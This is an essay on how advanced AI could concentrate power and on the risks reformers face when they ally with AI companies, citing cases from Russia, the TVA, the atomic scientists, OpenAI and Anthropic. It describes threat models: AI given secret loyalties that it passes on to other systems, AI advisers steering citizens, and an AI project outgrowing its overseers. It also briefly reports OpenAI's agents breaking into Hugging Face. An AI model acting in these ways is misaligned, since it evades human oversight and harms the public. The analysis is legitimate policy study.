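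Hellman compared post-communist countries using reform scores from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Inequality had risen most in countries that reformed partway. The countries that reformed most tended to have frequent changes of government and broad coalitions. This contradicted the common advice that reforming governments need protection from voters until the benefits arrive. Hellman thought these governments needed protection at least as much from those who had gained from partial reform.

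His comparison does not establish causation. Poland and Hungary had competitive politics and thorough reforms, but they could also expect to join the European Union, which rewarded both. Timothy Frye, in *Building States and Markets after Communism* (2010), later found that democracy was associated with more reform mainly where politics was not sharply polarised. Where politics was sharply polarised, as in Russia in 1996, nobody could rely on a policy surviving the next election.

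Russia's experience supports Hellman's mechanism, but the winners there differed in how much they owed to reform. The red directors, who were already powerful before reform began, lobbied successfully in the early 1990s to keep oil and gas prices controlled, which earned plant managers billions of dollars. The new owners of Yukos and Sibneft owed much more to reform and came to want some of its next steps. They adopted international accounting standards and appointed independent directors to attract foreign investors. Winners may want better laws if they own something they hope to sell, but they will defend a gap between two prices if their profits come from it.

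China's dual-track system was also a partial reform that enriched insiders, but the market outside the plan grew until their access to cheap state goods mattered much less. A government that allies with AI companies cannot count on the same result, because the privileged companies may be the fastest-growing part of the economy.

### When rulers need fewer people

Russia's bankers never became powerful enough to do without the state, and the state needed voters, soldiers and workers. Advanced AI could change this by replacing people who can refuse an order.

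Suppose a president attempts a coup that needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only 11 per cent. If automated forces reduce the number of commanders needed to two, the chance rises to 64 per cent. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their choices are not independent. A few battalions have sometimes carried out a successful coup by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it, but even those plotters had to worry about what other soldiers would do.

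80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group could gain control of automated forces. Developers might train military AI to obey a head of state rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty. Those systems would behave normally until they could help, and would pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to build. A company or country far ahead in hacking might take over or switch off other people's military systems. An alliance could make the first two easier if it made one company the army's main supplier and left nobody outside with the skill to inspect its work.

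AI could also make refusal more reliable. Soldiers may obey an illegal order out of fear or habit, whereas an army of AI systems trained to follow the law might refuse it together. But a single flaw in their training, or a single person able to change it, could affect the whole army. The safeguard therefore depends on how well outsiders can examine the systems and find what their makers missed.

Money could have a similar effect. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because productive workers pay more tax. That reason disappears if AI companies supply most of the revenue. A country or company might also outgrow everyone else. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3, has half of world output within five years and 99 per cent within twenty-five. It would have to keep its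 technological lead throughout, while competitors tried to copy the technology, steal it or stop selling it the materials it needs.

### Concentration without a coup

Power could also concentrate while every institution keeps operating. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn in 2029 to do AI research as well as people. Because it fears China, the American government merges all American AI development into a secret project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security, data analysis and AI advisers.

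By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex and another company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. He drops the idea because the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he does. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it from systems that the same companies built. By 2035, the executives could seize the council but don't need to.

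In this story Apex never has a majority. It gains control because the other six members depend on it for information, so a reformer who had bargained hard over the number of seats would have missed the source of its power. Reformers would also struggle to decide when to leave, since each step is small and has a plausible justification. The story is deliberately simple and shows only that the scenario is internally consistent. In reality, rival companies and foreign governments would have strong reasons to expose biased advice.

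*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what rulers might do if AI made it cheap to change people's minds. A ruler needs majority support for each policy but does not know which policy he will want next. If 80 per cent of people favour a policy and he later wants the opposite, he has to persuade 30 per cent of the population. If only 52 per cent favour it, he has to persuade 2 per cent. When the cost rises with the square of the number persuaded, the first task costs 225 times as much as the second. A ruler without rivals therefore does best to keep the public almost evenly divided, and he moves it there faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

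When two opposed groups take turns in power, a divided public is also easy for the other side to win over, so each group has some reason to build a larger majority that its rival cannot easily reverse. Competition changes what the rulers want the public to think, but both groups still try to shape public opinion. The model assumes that persuasion works and that voters cannot protect themselves against it, so it supports the concern about elections but doesn't show how large the danger is.

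### Incumbents as a check on each other

Working with established incumbents may nevertheless be one of the better protections against a newcomer that tries to take everything. 80,000 Hours expects today's powerful people to fight hard to keep what they have. This can help even if their motives are selfish. A legislature that wants to keep its authority and a company that wants to keep its customers may both oppose an attempt to replace them.

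Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers which kind of AI project would be most likely to become a world government in practice if self-improving AI gave the first project an overwhelming lead. A private company is the least likely, because its own government starts with far more military power and can monitor it and take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, though foreign governments might threaten war or withhold parts for making chips unless they got access to the technology.

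Forethought still thinks this scenario is a reason to prefer a government-led project. Companies did not design their boards to restrain political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it once the AI obeyed him. The government would probably step in anyway, and in a hurry. Forethought would rather have a coalition of democracies, in which the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. But a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would leave fewer outsiders able to restrain it.

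#### Two vetoes

In Bostrom's model, the company and its host government can each stop a dangerous project, but the value of the second veto depends on how independently they decide. Suppose each would approve a particular dangerous project 30 per cent of the time. If their decisions are independent, both approve it only 9 per cent of the time. If they always agree, both approve it 30 per cent of the time and the second veto adds nothing. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, both approve it about 20 per cent of the time.

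A lucrative military contract between the company and the ministry, or executives who move between them, would make their decisions more alike. Two vetoes also stop some useful projects. If each party independently approves 90 per cent of useful projects, only 81 per cent get approval from both. Neither party can veto what it does not know about, so a company that uses its best systems in secret escapes the government's veto, whatever the government's legal powers.

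### One merged project

If a government merged the leading companies into one public-private project, it would replace several decisions with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this would concentrate power in several ways. The project would have more resources than any single company has now. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. It would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse ones. And it would probably be closer to the president than any of several companies could be.

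Reformers might still want a merger, because companies that do not compete have less reason to neglect safety. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought replies that regulation could restrain much of the competition, and that companies also compete to look responsible and to find faults in each other's products. A merger might not slow the race with China either. It would pool American computing power, but could also prompt China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal the technology.

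To limit abuse by a merged project, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, require the project to report what its systems can do, and forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought objects that the people in charge could reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. It concludes tentatively that a merger would do more harm than good, and stresses that nobody should be confident either way. A merger is also harder to reverse than competition, which gives reformers another reason for caution. A government can merge separate companies later if competition proves too dangerous, but a project that has grown more powerful than its overseers may refuse to be split up.

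### Signs that an alliance is concentrating power

Because power can concentrate gradually, reformers need to watch for signs that appear before anyone has won. One is a growing gap between the AI systems that alliance members use and those available to everyone else. Some systems are too dangerous to release, so there can be good reasons for the gap, but the alliance could still give access to legislators, courts and independent auditors. If they get only the public version, they will have to oversee people who have much better advice than they do.

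The number of bodies that can stop a decision also matters, counting only those with their own information, staff and money. Apex's council had nine members but arguably only one source of advice. Reformers can ask when each body last refused something the strongest partner wanted, and what happened to the people who refused. New oversight that gives officials more control over AI companies can make it easier for an official to seize power, even though it makes it harder for an executive to do so.

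Rules that keep out newcomers are harder to interpret, because a real safety standard will also exclude some companies. A reformer can check whether the rule binds existing companies equally and whether outsiders can find out in advance how to meet it. Russia's auction organisers excluded bidders for faults that might also have disqualified the winners. Incumbents' support for an expensive licence is also suspicious if they resist inspection of their own work.

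Secrecy makes all of this harder to detect. AI companies have legitimate secrets, including their models, which a thief could copy. They have less reason to hide the terms of a government contract, the rules their systems follow, or who can change those rules. Whistleblower protections help because employees will often be the first to learn about a hidden arrangement. Even published terms can mislead. On paper, the Russian government was borrowing money and could have its shares back by September. Reformers should therefore ask what the parties expect to happen as well as what they have signed.

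## How an alliance changes the reformers

Reformers can hold a partner to every written term and still lose if, by the end, they no longer want what they set out to get. One way this happens is co-optation, which usually means that an organisation absorbs its critics and their opposition weakens while its policy changes little. In the study that made the term famous, however, the absorbing organisation also changed.

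### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Its leaders were reformers with federal money but few local allies. They promised to work through the "grass roots". In practice, they handed the farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, whose advisers were close to the better-off farmers.

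The sociologist Philip Selznick described the result in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The colleges and their allies protected the TVA from local opposition. In return, the TVA's agricultural staff sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers, and opposed keeping wide strips of public land around the new reservoirs.

Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to head off a threat to its stability or existence. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly shares real power with a group strong enough to demand it, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did with the land-grant colleges, and its policy moves towards what that group wants. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives people a public role and some of the responsibility but keeps the decisions. Reformers who join an incumbent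 usually hope for a share of the power, but they may be co-opted only formally.

*On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015) reports that fifty years later Selznick was still warning organisations not to let co-optation compromise too many of their goals. His warning also applies to reformers who bring powerful people into their own organisation. The TVA may not be a pure case of co-optation, though, since *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis, puts more weight on open conflict and "ruthless domination" in the agency's early years.

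### What each side changed

Asking what the incumbent did that it would not otherwise have done, and what the reformers stopped saying or doing, helps to identify co-optation.

| | The incumbent changed course | The incumbent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers gave something up | Compromise | Co-optation, or an honest change of mind |
| Reformers gave nothing up | Successful persuasion | Ignored advice |

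Capture differs from co-optation in that it happens to a public rule or regulator, which ends up serving the industry it was meant to constrain. An AI company that hires its fiercest critic may have co-opted her. It would be capture if she then helped the company write a licensing law that only it could satisfy.

Co-optation is hard to distinguish from an honest change of mind. People who join a company learn things outsiders don't know, which may show that some of their old criticisms were wrong. Three signs would point to honest persuasion: the reformers can explain their new view to outsiders, they keep it after they leave, and they have also changed their minds on some points against the company's interest. None of these is conclusive, since a former employee who owns shares, for example, still has a reason to think well of the company.

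It is also hard to judge how the alliance affects the incumbent, because nobody can observe what the incumbent would have done without the reformers. Reformers can make this easier by writing down what they expect that to be before they join.

### Why people inside grow quieter

An adviser who can see unreleased systems and talk to the chief executive may lose that access by objecting. Suppose she thinks she can oppose the leadership publicly only once before that happens. She will want to save that objection for the most important decision. If AI keeps becoming more powerful, next year's decision will always look more important than this year's, so she may never object, even though she has a sensible reason for waiting each time.

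Money has a similar effect. Employees who hold shares lose wealth if a safety measure delays a product, and an advocacy group with one large donor will hesitate to criticise the donor's partners.

A group can also become milder without any member changing her mind. Suppose a company hires 50 firm critics and 50 mild ones. Each year 30 per cent of the firm critics resign or lose their jobs, compared with 10 per cent of the mild ones. After three years about 17 firm critics and 36 mild ones remain, so the firm critics have gone from half of the group to about a third. The shift is faster if the company also prefers mild applicants when it fills the vacancies. Asking the remaining critics whether the company has influenced them will not reveal the shift, because they will truthfully say that it has not.

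Some reformers' beliefs change. They spend their days with intelligent colleagues who think the work is going well, and they hear about the company's difficulties in detail while the public's interests stay abstract. It is also uncomfortable for them to believe their own work is dangerous.

The incumbent may gain even if its new allies never soften, because their presence reassures outsiders. Hoffman thought this was what OpenAI really got from the 2017 grant, since the funder was vouching for it as a safety venture. Such reassurance can weaken the case for outside rules. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and others opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, partly by arguing for self-regulation. Lawfare replied that anyone who wants self-regulation has to learn from the failure of OpenAI's non-profit board.

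### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the atomic bomb first advised leaders privately and later campaigned in public. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a consultant to the bomb project, urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. He hoped this would make international control possible. Churchill was dismissive when they met in May, while Roosevelt was friendly in August. In September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated and to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

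When James Franck, a German refugee physicist, joined the project's Chicago laboratory in 1942, he negotiated a promise that he could present his views on the bomb's use to a top government official if the United States built it first. In June 1945 he and six colleagues wrote the Franck Report, which argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

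Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the secretary of war. Within days, four senior scientists on an official advisory panel, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

There is no sign that the Franck Report changed what the government did. The scientists who signed it kept their opinion, though secrecy prevented them from voicing it in public. The panel's role is less clear. The government followed the scientists it had chosen to consult, as would be expected if it had picked people likely to agree with it, but Oppenheimer and his colleagues may simply have judged that a demonstration would not end the war.

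In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted to govern atomic energy in peacetime. The bill would have allowed serving military officers to hold leading posts in the new agency and set severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, another member of the panel, endorsed it. Many of the younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were dismayed. They formed associations, lobbied congressmen and reporters in Washington, and found support among unions, churches and civic groups.

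Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support from May-Johnson. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, put atomic energy under five civilian commissioners. It also kept strict secrecy, gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee, and largely cut Britain off from American research. International control, which Bohr and Franck had cared about most, was never established.

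The campaign achieved something that private advice had not, but its goal was easier. Bohr and Franck wanted to change how two governments used their most secret weapon in the middle of a war. The campaigners wanted a different domestic law in peacetime, and they had help from McMahon and from officials who disliked the War Department's bill for their own reasons. Their years inside the project also helped, because the public and Congress listened to them as the people who had built the bomb.

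### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy set itself a similar test in 2017. It planned to review each year whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and to press for research on making AI safe and for analysis of future policy problems. In early 2018 OpenAI listed four directors, Karnofsky and three of its founders.

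Outsiders can hardly tell whether he changed anything. A participant in an online discussion recalled someone at the funder saying that the seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. She may have been right, but the account is second-hand and lacks details. Reformers who sign such an agreement cannot show that their alliance worked, while the incumbent benefits from their endorsement whether or not it did.

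There is slightly more evidence about how the alliance affected Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's staff reviewed the grant announcement before it was published, a common courtesy that also gave OpenAI a chance to object to how its new partner described it. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Such friendships make it easier to learn what is happening inside a laboratory, but they also make it more painful to denounce the laboratory.

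The announcement also said that the two organisations no longer had any clear disagreement. Open Philanthropy had earlier disliked OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because it thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. It said OpenAI's later publications had moved towards this view. That shift came before the grant, so the board seat can't have caused it.

#### The attempt to remove Altman

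Karnofsky had left the board by 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fan and Nguyen, OpenAI said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this hindered their work.

Two of those directors described the problem in 2026, at the trial of a 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. Helen Toner testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, who joined in 2018, believed at first that OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and she testified that the directors came to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

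Altman had also tried to get Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper criticising OpenAI's safety practices, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. After the board dismissed him, more than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to quit. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner and McCauley, left. The new board gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, a non-voting observer seat.

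Co-optation describes these directors poorly, because they did not go quiet. They used the strongest power they had, and it failed because the staff sided with Altman. Their position did resemble Selznick's formal co-optation in one respect. They were legally responsible for OpenAI's mission, but the people they supervised had the information, the money and the employees' loyalty.

OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which differed in emphasis from McCauley's testimony. In the statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI mess resolved* (2024), the firm found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to OpenAI's summary, it also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".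 The two accounts are compatible, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product worries it. Both come through interested parties, since the reinstated management's board paid for the review and Musk's lawyers put the testimony before the jury.

CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The court therefore did not settle the underlying dispute, and Musk planned to appeal. A donor who waits to be sure that a gradual change is a betrayal may miss the deadline to sue.

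Some legal scholars think directors appointed to guard a company's mission can do too much as well as too little. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* argues that these directors answer to nobody with money at stake, and may harm the mission as well as the investors. Both complaints fit the events of November 2023, when the directors may have waited too long and then acted without securing the support of anyone they needed.

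The consequences for OpenAI's safety work are easier to see. Rosie Campbell worked on a team there that studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control most of it. She testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and she left because she saw no other job there that would let her do such work. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the non-profit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether the non-profit lacked money for any part of its mission. The reformers of 2017 now have a rich charity, but they had said they wanted a part in OpenAI's approach to safety.

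### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. They thus became an incumbent instead of allying with one. Their argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. Research on making such systems safe requires access to the most capable ones.
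3. A successful company can set standards that its competitors copy, and can speak to governments with authority.
4. So it is better for careful people to be among the leaders than to leave the lead to others.

Critics mostly attack the first step of the argument. A new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, so Anthropic may have sped up the race by joining it. By this argument, the benefits also appear only if the company stays near the front, which gives it a reason not to stop even when its own systems become dangerous.

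Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seemed to answer this worry. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within a year, though government pressure might have led them to write something similar without Anthropic.

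Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a report by the news site Semafor, the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful research. It also said that governments had moved slowly, that tests of dangerous capabilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Instead, it committed to publishing plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

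These reasons may well be right. A pause by one company does little good if several others carry on and catch up within months. But this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and knew it had competitors. Perhaps it expected them or their governments to accept similar limits, and changed its policy when they did not, which would be an honest response to evidence. Or perhaps the company, with many more customers, employees and investors than before, found a pause harder to contemplate and came to notice the arguments against it. Both explanations could be true of the same people, and they might be unable to say which mattered more.

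Anthropic's investors have some power over the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a large enough majority of them can dismiss the people responsible for protecting its mission, a provision intended to avoid the sort of trouble OpenAI had. This protects the company if those people act recklessly, but it also limits how far they can oppose investors.

Anthropic could have promised from the beginning to pause only if its main competitors did too. It would have received less praise but had less to take back. Reformers who relied on the original promise, for instance by taking jobs at the company or campaigning less hard for a law, cannot easily recover what they gave up.

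### Do reformers seek too much power?

Reformers who gain influence can also alarm people outside the alliance. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo calls the AI safety movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems and favours keeping some research secret. Ngo accepts that nobody achieves much without some power, but he thinks the movement seeks it more than most advocacy groups do, because it reasons from goals to means, feels that time is short and concentrates on elites.

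Outsiders cannot inspect anyone's motives, so they look at who would end up with more power. Ngo thinks this habit is sensible because people often invent good reasons for wanting power. It has already led to criticism of billionaire philanthropy, journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement in favour of open and rapid AI development. He expects the struggle for control over AI to get harder as more people realise how valuable that control is, since some of them will be extremely good at winning such struggles. When Bohr sought a private hearing, two heads of government similarly began to treat him as a security risk.

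Ngo favours competent officials over merely worried ones. He also recommends more attention to legitimacy, through work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power. In a later addition, he warns against believing that one's job is to "ensure" a good outcome. People who believe this try to control others, meet resistance, become more worried and then seek even more control.

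Several readers found this hard to accept from Ngo, an employee of OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any of its critics. They said much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like his. One compared him to a tobacco company employee advising public health campaigners, who should mention his job even though his advice might be sincere and useful. Ngo then added a disclosure. His essay answers the substance of the criticism by arguing that people already expect companies to seek power and distrust them for it, while the safety movement may not notice that it provokes the same reaction.

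Other readers doubted Ngo's comparison with other movements, for which he offered no measurements. Environmentalists also want to reorganise much of the economy, and anyone who asks polluters to pay will meet resistance, however modestly they behave. Some objected that people who ask the government to regulate AI don't gain power by doing so. Ngo replied that many proposed rules would let safety specialists decide which models are allowed, and that opponents would react to this even if the specialists didn't want that role.

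A reviewer who later returned to the essay thought its facts were sound but its advice had mattered little. The reviewer believed that American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent, so AI safety would become partisan however legitimate its advocates tried to be. Reformers would then have to choose between keeping the subject obscure and accepting a fight over it. If that is right, legitimacy still has some value, but it won't produce the broad agreement Ngo hoped for.

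### The cost of staying out

The best reply to all these worries is that if reformers turn down a position of influence, someone else will take it. Reformers who refuse keep their independence but may leave the decisions to people who care less. Campbell's testimony supports this, since she thought safety had weaker advocates at OpenAI after McCauley and Toner left. But the reply has limits, because the two were directors for years and could not make OpenAI's managers keep them informed.

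The case for joining a dangerous race depends partly on how much joining will change the reformers. Suppose reformers are considering starting an AI company. If they stay out, a careless company will lead and the chance of a disaster is 30 per cent. If they join, they have a 20 per cent chance of leading, and the chance of a disaster under their leadership is 10 per cent. On these invented numbers, joining lowers the overall risk from 30 to 26 per cent, so it is worthwhile only if the extra competition adds less than 4 percentage points. Now suppose commercial pressure makes the reformers half as careful as they intended, so the risk under their leadership is 20 per cent. Joining then lowers the overall risk only to 28 per cent, and the benefit disappears if the extra competition adds 2 percentage points.

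Reformers tend to use the first calculation, because few people expect their own success to corrupt them. They could ask others to make the estimate for them. Before accepting a post, a reformer could also give a trusted outsider a dated note saying what she hopes to change and what would make her resign. If those conditions for resigning arise, she may still find good reasons to stay, but she will have to explain them to the outsider.

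Some members of a movement can work inside a company while others criticise it from outside. Between them they can combine knowledge of the technology with the freedom to campaign, as the scientists of 1945, who knew about the bomb, did after the war. This works only if the critics do not depend on the insiders for money. By Hoffman's count, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in 2017 was larger than all its other grants for AI safety combined. As a result, many of the people best placed to criticise OpenAI were looking for support from a funder with a seat on its board.

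## The case for allying with the public instead

Reformers who rely on a company or a rich donor have reason to avoid offending them. Some writers conclude that reformers should seek support from voters, unions, churches and other mass groups instead, and build a popular coalition to constrain incumbents. Their argument goes:

1. Incumbents make lasting concessions only under pressure.
2. The public can apply that pressure, because politicians need votes and companies need workers and customers, and both need people to accept their authority.
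3. The public will lose much of this power as AI takes over people's work, including that of soldiers and officials.
4. So reformers should organise the public while it still counts.

The urgency comes from the third premise. If automation weakens the public only slowly, reformers can try private negotiation first and turn to the public if that fails.

### Do incumbents concede without pressure?

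Insiders have won some AI policies without a mass campaign. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's institute for testing AI models, and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has delayed parts of the Act. Neither had a large organised public to defend it. Amba Kak helps run a research institute that long concentrated on government policy. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she concludes that policy work will fail unless "power is built from below".

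Disputes over data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, are a closer comparison. In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. According to Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, residents organised a petition, climate activists occupied the council building, and allies in parliament pressed ministers about the state-owned part of the site. The council approved the project anyway. Voters then gave a council majority to a local party that opposed it, the Dutch Senate blocked the land sale, and Meta gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands now allows the largest data centres at only two sites.

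Irish campaigners also wanted a moratorium and backed a bill for one in parliament. In 2021 the grid operator, not parliament, imposed one because it feared blackouts around Dublin. It lapsed in December 2025, and the campaigners had no law to defend. These are only two cases, and the Truthout article comes from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements and advises campaigners. The Dutch campaigners were also lucky that Meta needed land from the state.

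Workers have won concessions too. Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and got a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. The studios had no good substitute for them at the time.

### Worried but not organised

Most British people are uneasy about AI. In *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults, 69 per cent were concerned about it, 19 per cent were excited, and 65 per cent thought it was developing too fast. Americans are divided. In a 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, reported by the left-wing site ZNetwork, 39 per cent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, while 9 per cent thought it did more good than harm and about half chose neither. Opposition to local data centres is more widespread. Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose one in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant.

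Public worry about AI puts little pressure on politicians if people vote on other issues. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that the public could probably outweigh the AI companies, but only if AI became one of the public's top two or three priorities, which it is not. People also disagree about remedies. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that American conservatives would grudgingly accept specific rules but distrusted "more regulation" in general. Liberals liked the specific rules, though some expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly.

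Few people have joined campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Britain's largest AI protest up to that time, in February 2026, drew about 300 people to march past the London offices of AI companies, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Interest rose later that year. After OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face, about 100 people a week volunteered for PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful models. In the week that an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, 681 people volunteered, according to a news report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. By comparison, Seattle's council received more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres.

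In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial that tested 11 arguments about the harms of AI on 3,467 British adults and measured how willing they were to act on each. Environmental damage scored highest on the trial's index, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. Job losses scored 58 and harm to relationships 38. These scores are relative, not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Willingness to act was more closely associated with anger than with fear.

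*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an earlier test with 1,063 people, also found that arguments about extinction moved people least, but its results differed on jobs, which ranked at the top along with children. Both studies measured reactions soon after people read a message. Social Change Lab, while raising money for its research, warned in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilize people in practice.

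A further problem for reformers whose main concern is catastrophe is that a public campaign can succeed without reducing that risk. Campaigners in Uruguay found that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google eventually went ahead with a smaller one that did not use water for cooling. This was a victory for people worried about drought, but it did not limit how the computers could be used.

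### The US Climate Action Partnership

American environmentalists bargained with industry instead, and lost. In January 2007 four environmental groups, including Environmental Defense and the Natural Resources Defense Council, formed the US Climate Action Partnership with ten large companies to ask Congress for a national limit on greenhouse gases. The companies included General Electric, DuPont, BP America and Duke Energy, which burned large amounts of coal. Ford, General Motors and ConocoPhillips joined later.

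The partners agreed on cap and trade. The government would limit total emissions, lower the limit over time and issue permits that companies could buy and sell. The environmental groups would get a binding limit, and the companies would get many free permits, the option of paying for cheaper cuts elsewhere, and a single national system they had helped design. Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey used much of this in their climate bill. It aimed to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 per cent below by 2050, and at first it would have given away about 85 per cent of the permits. The House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 to 212.

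In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of 100 votes to stop opponents from blocking the bill. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican helping to write a Senate version, withdrew in April. In July the Democratic leaders gave up without holding a vote.

The political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the climate bill's failure on a lack of organised public support. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), she compared the bill with the health insurance law that the same Congress passed in March 2010. Supporters of health reform had built a coalition, with organisers in many states, that demanded more than the insiders expected to win. Climate campaigners had relied on the corporate bargain and on vague advertising about green jobs. Conservative voters had turned against climate rules, and Republican senators feared losing primaries to challengers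 from the right, which a deal with chief executives could not prevent. Skocpol preferred a simpler law that would charge for permits and pay the proceeds to citizens in equal shares, which would give ordinary people something to defend.

The bill's failure has other explanations. Unemployment was close to 10 per cent, which made it a bad time to raise energy prices. President Obama put health reform first. *As the World Burns* (2010), by the journalist Ryan Lizza, describes how the White House gave away concessions, such as more offshore drilling, before the senators could trade them for votes. Cap and trade also divided Democrats by region, because some came from states that depended on coal or heavy industry. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

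These explanations weaken Skocpol's comparison, since health reform did not threaten the economy of particular states in the same way. Even a large climate movement might not have won over senators from coal country. But she was right that the corporate alliance could not win voters' support for the bill. It could not secure the full support of its own members either. BP and ConocoPhillips also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against the bill in August 2009.

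Research on the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the bill, somewhat supports her view that organised citizens matter. *Do Protests Work?*, a review of natural experiments, includes a study that compares places where it rained on the day of the movement's April 2009 rallies with places that stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home but probably has little other effect on politics. Rallies were bigger in the dry places, and Republicans won more votes there the following year.

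### Leicht's case against a movement

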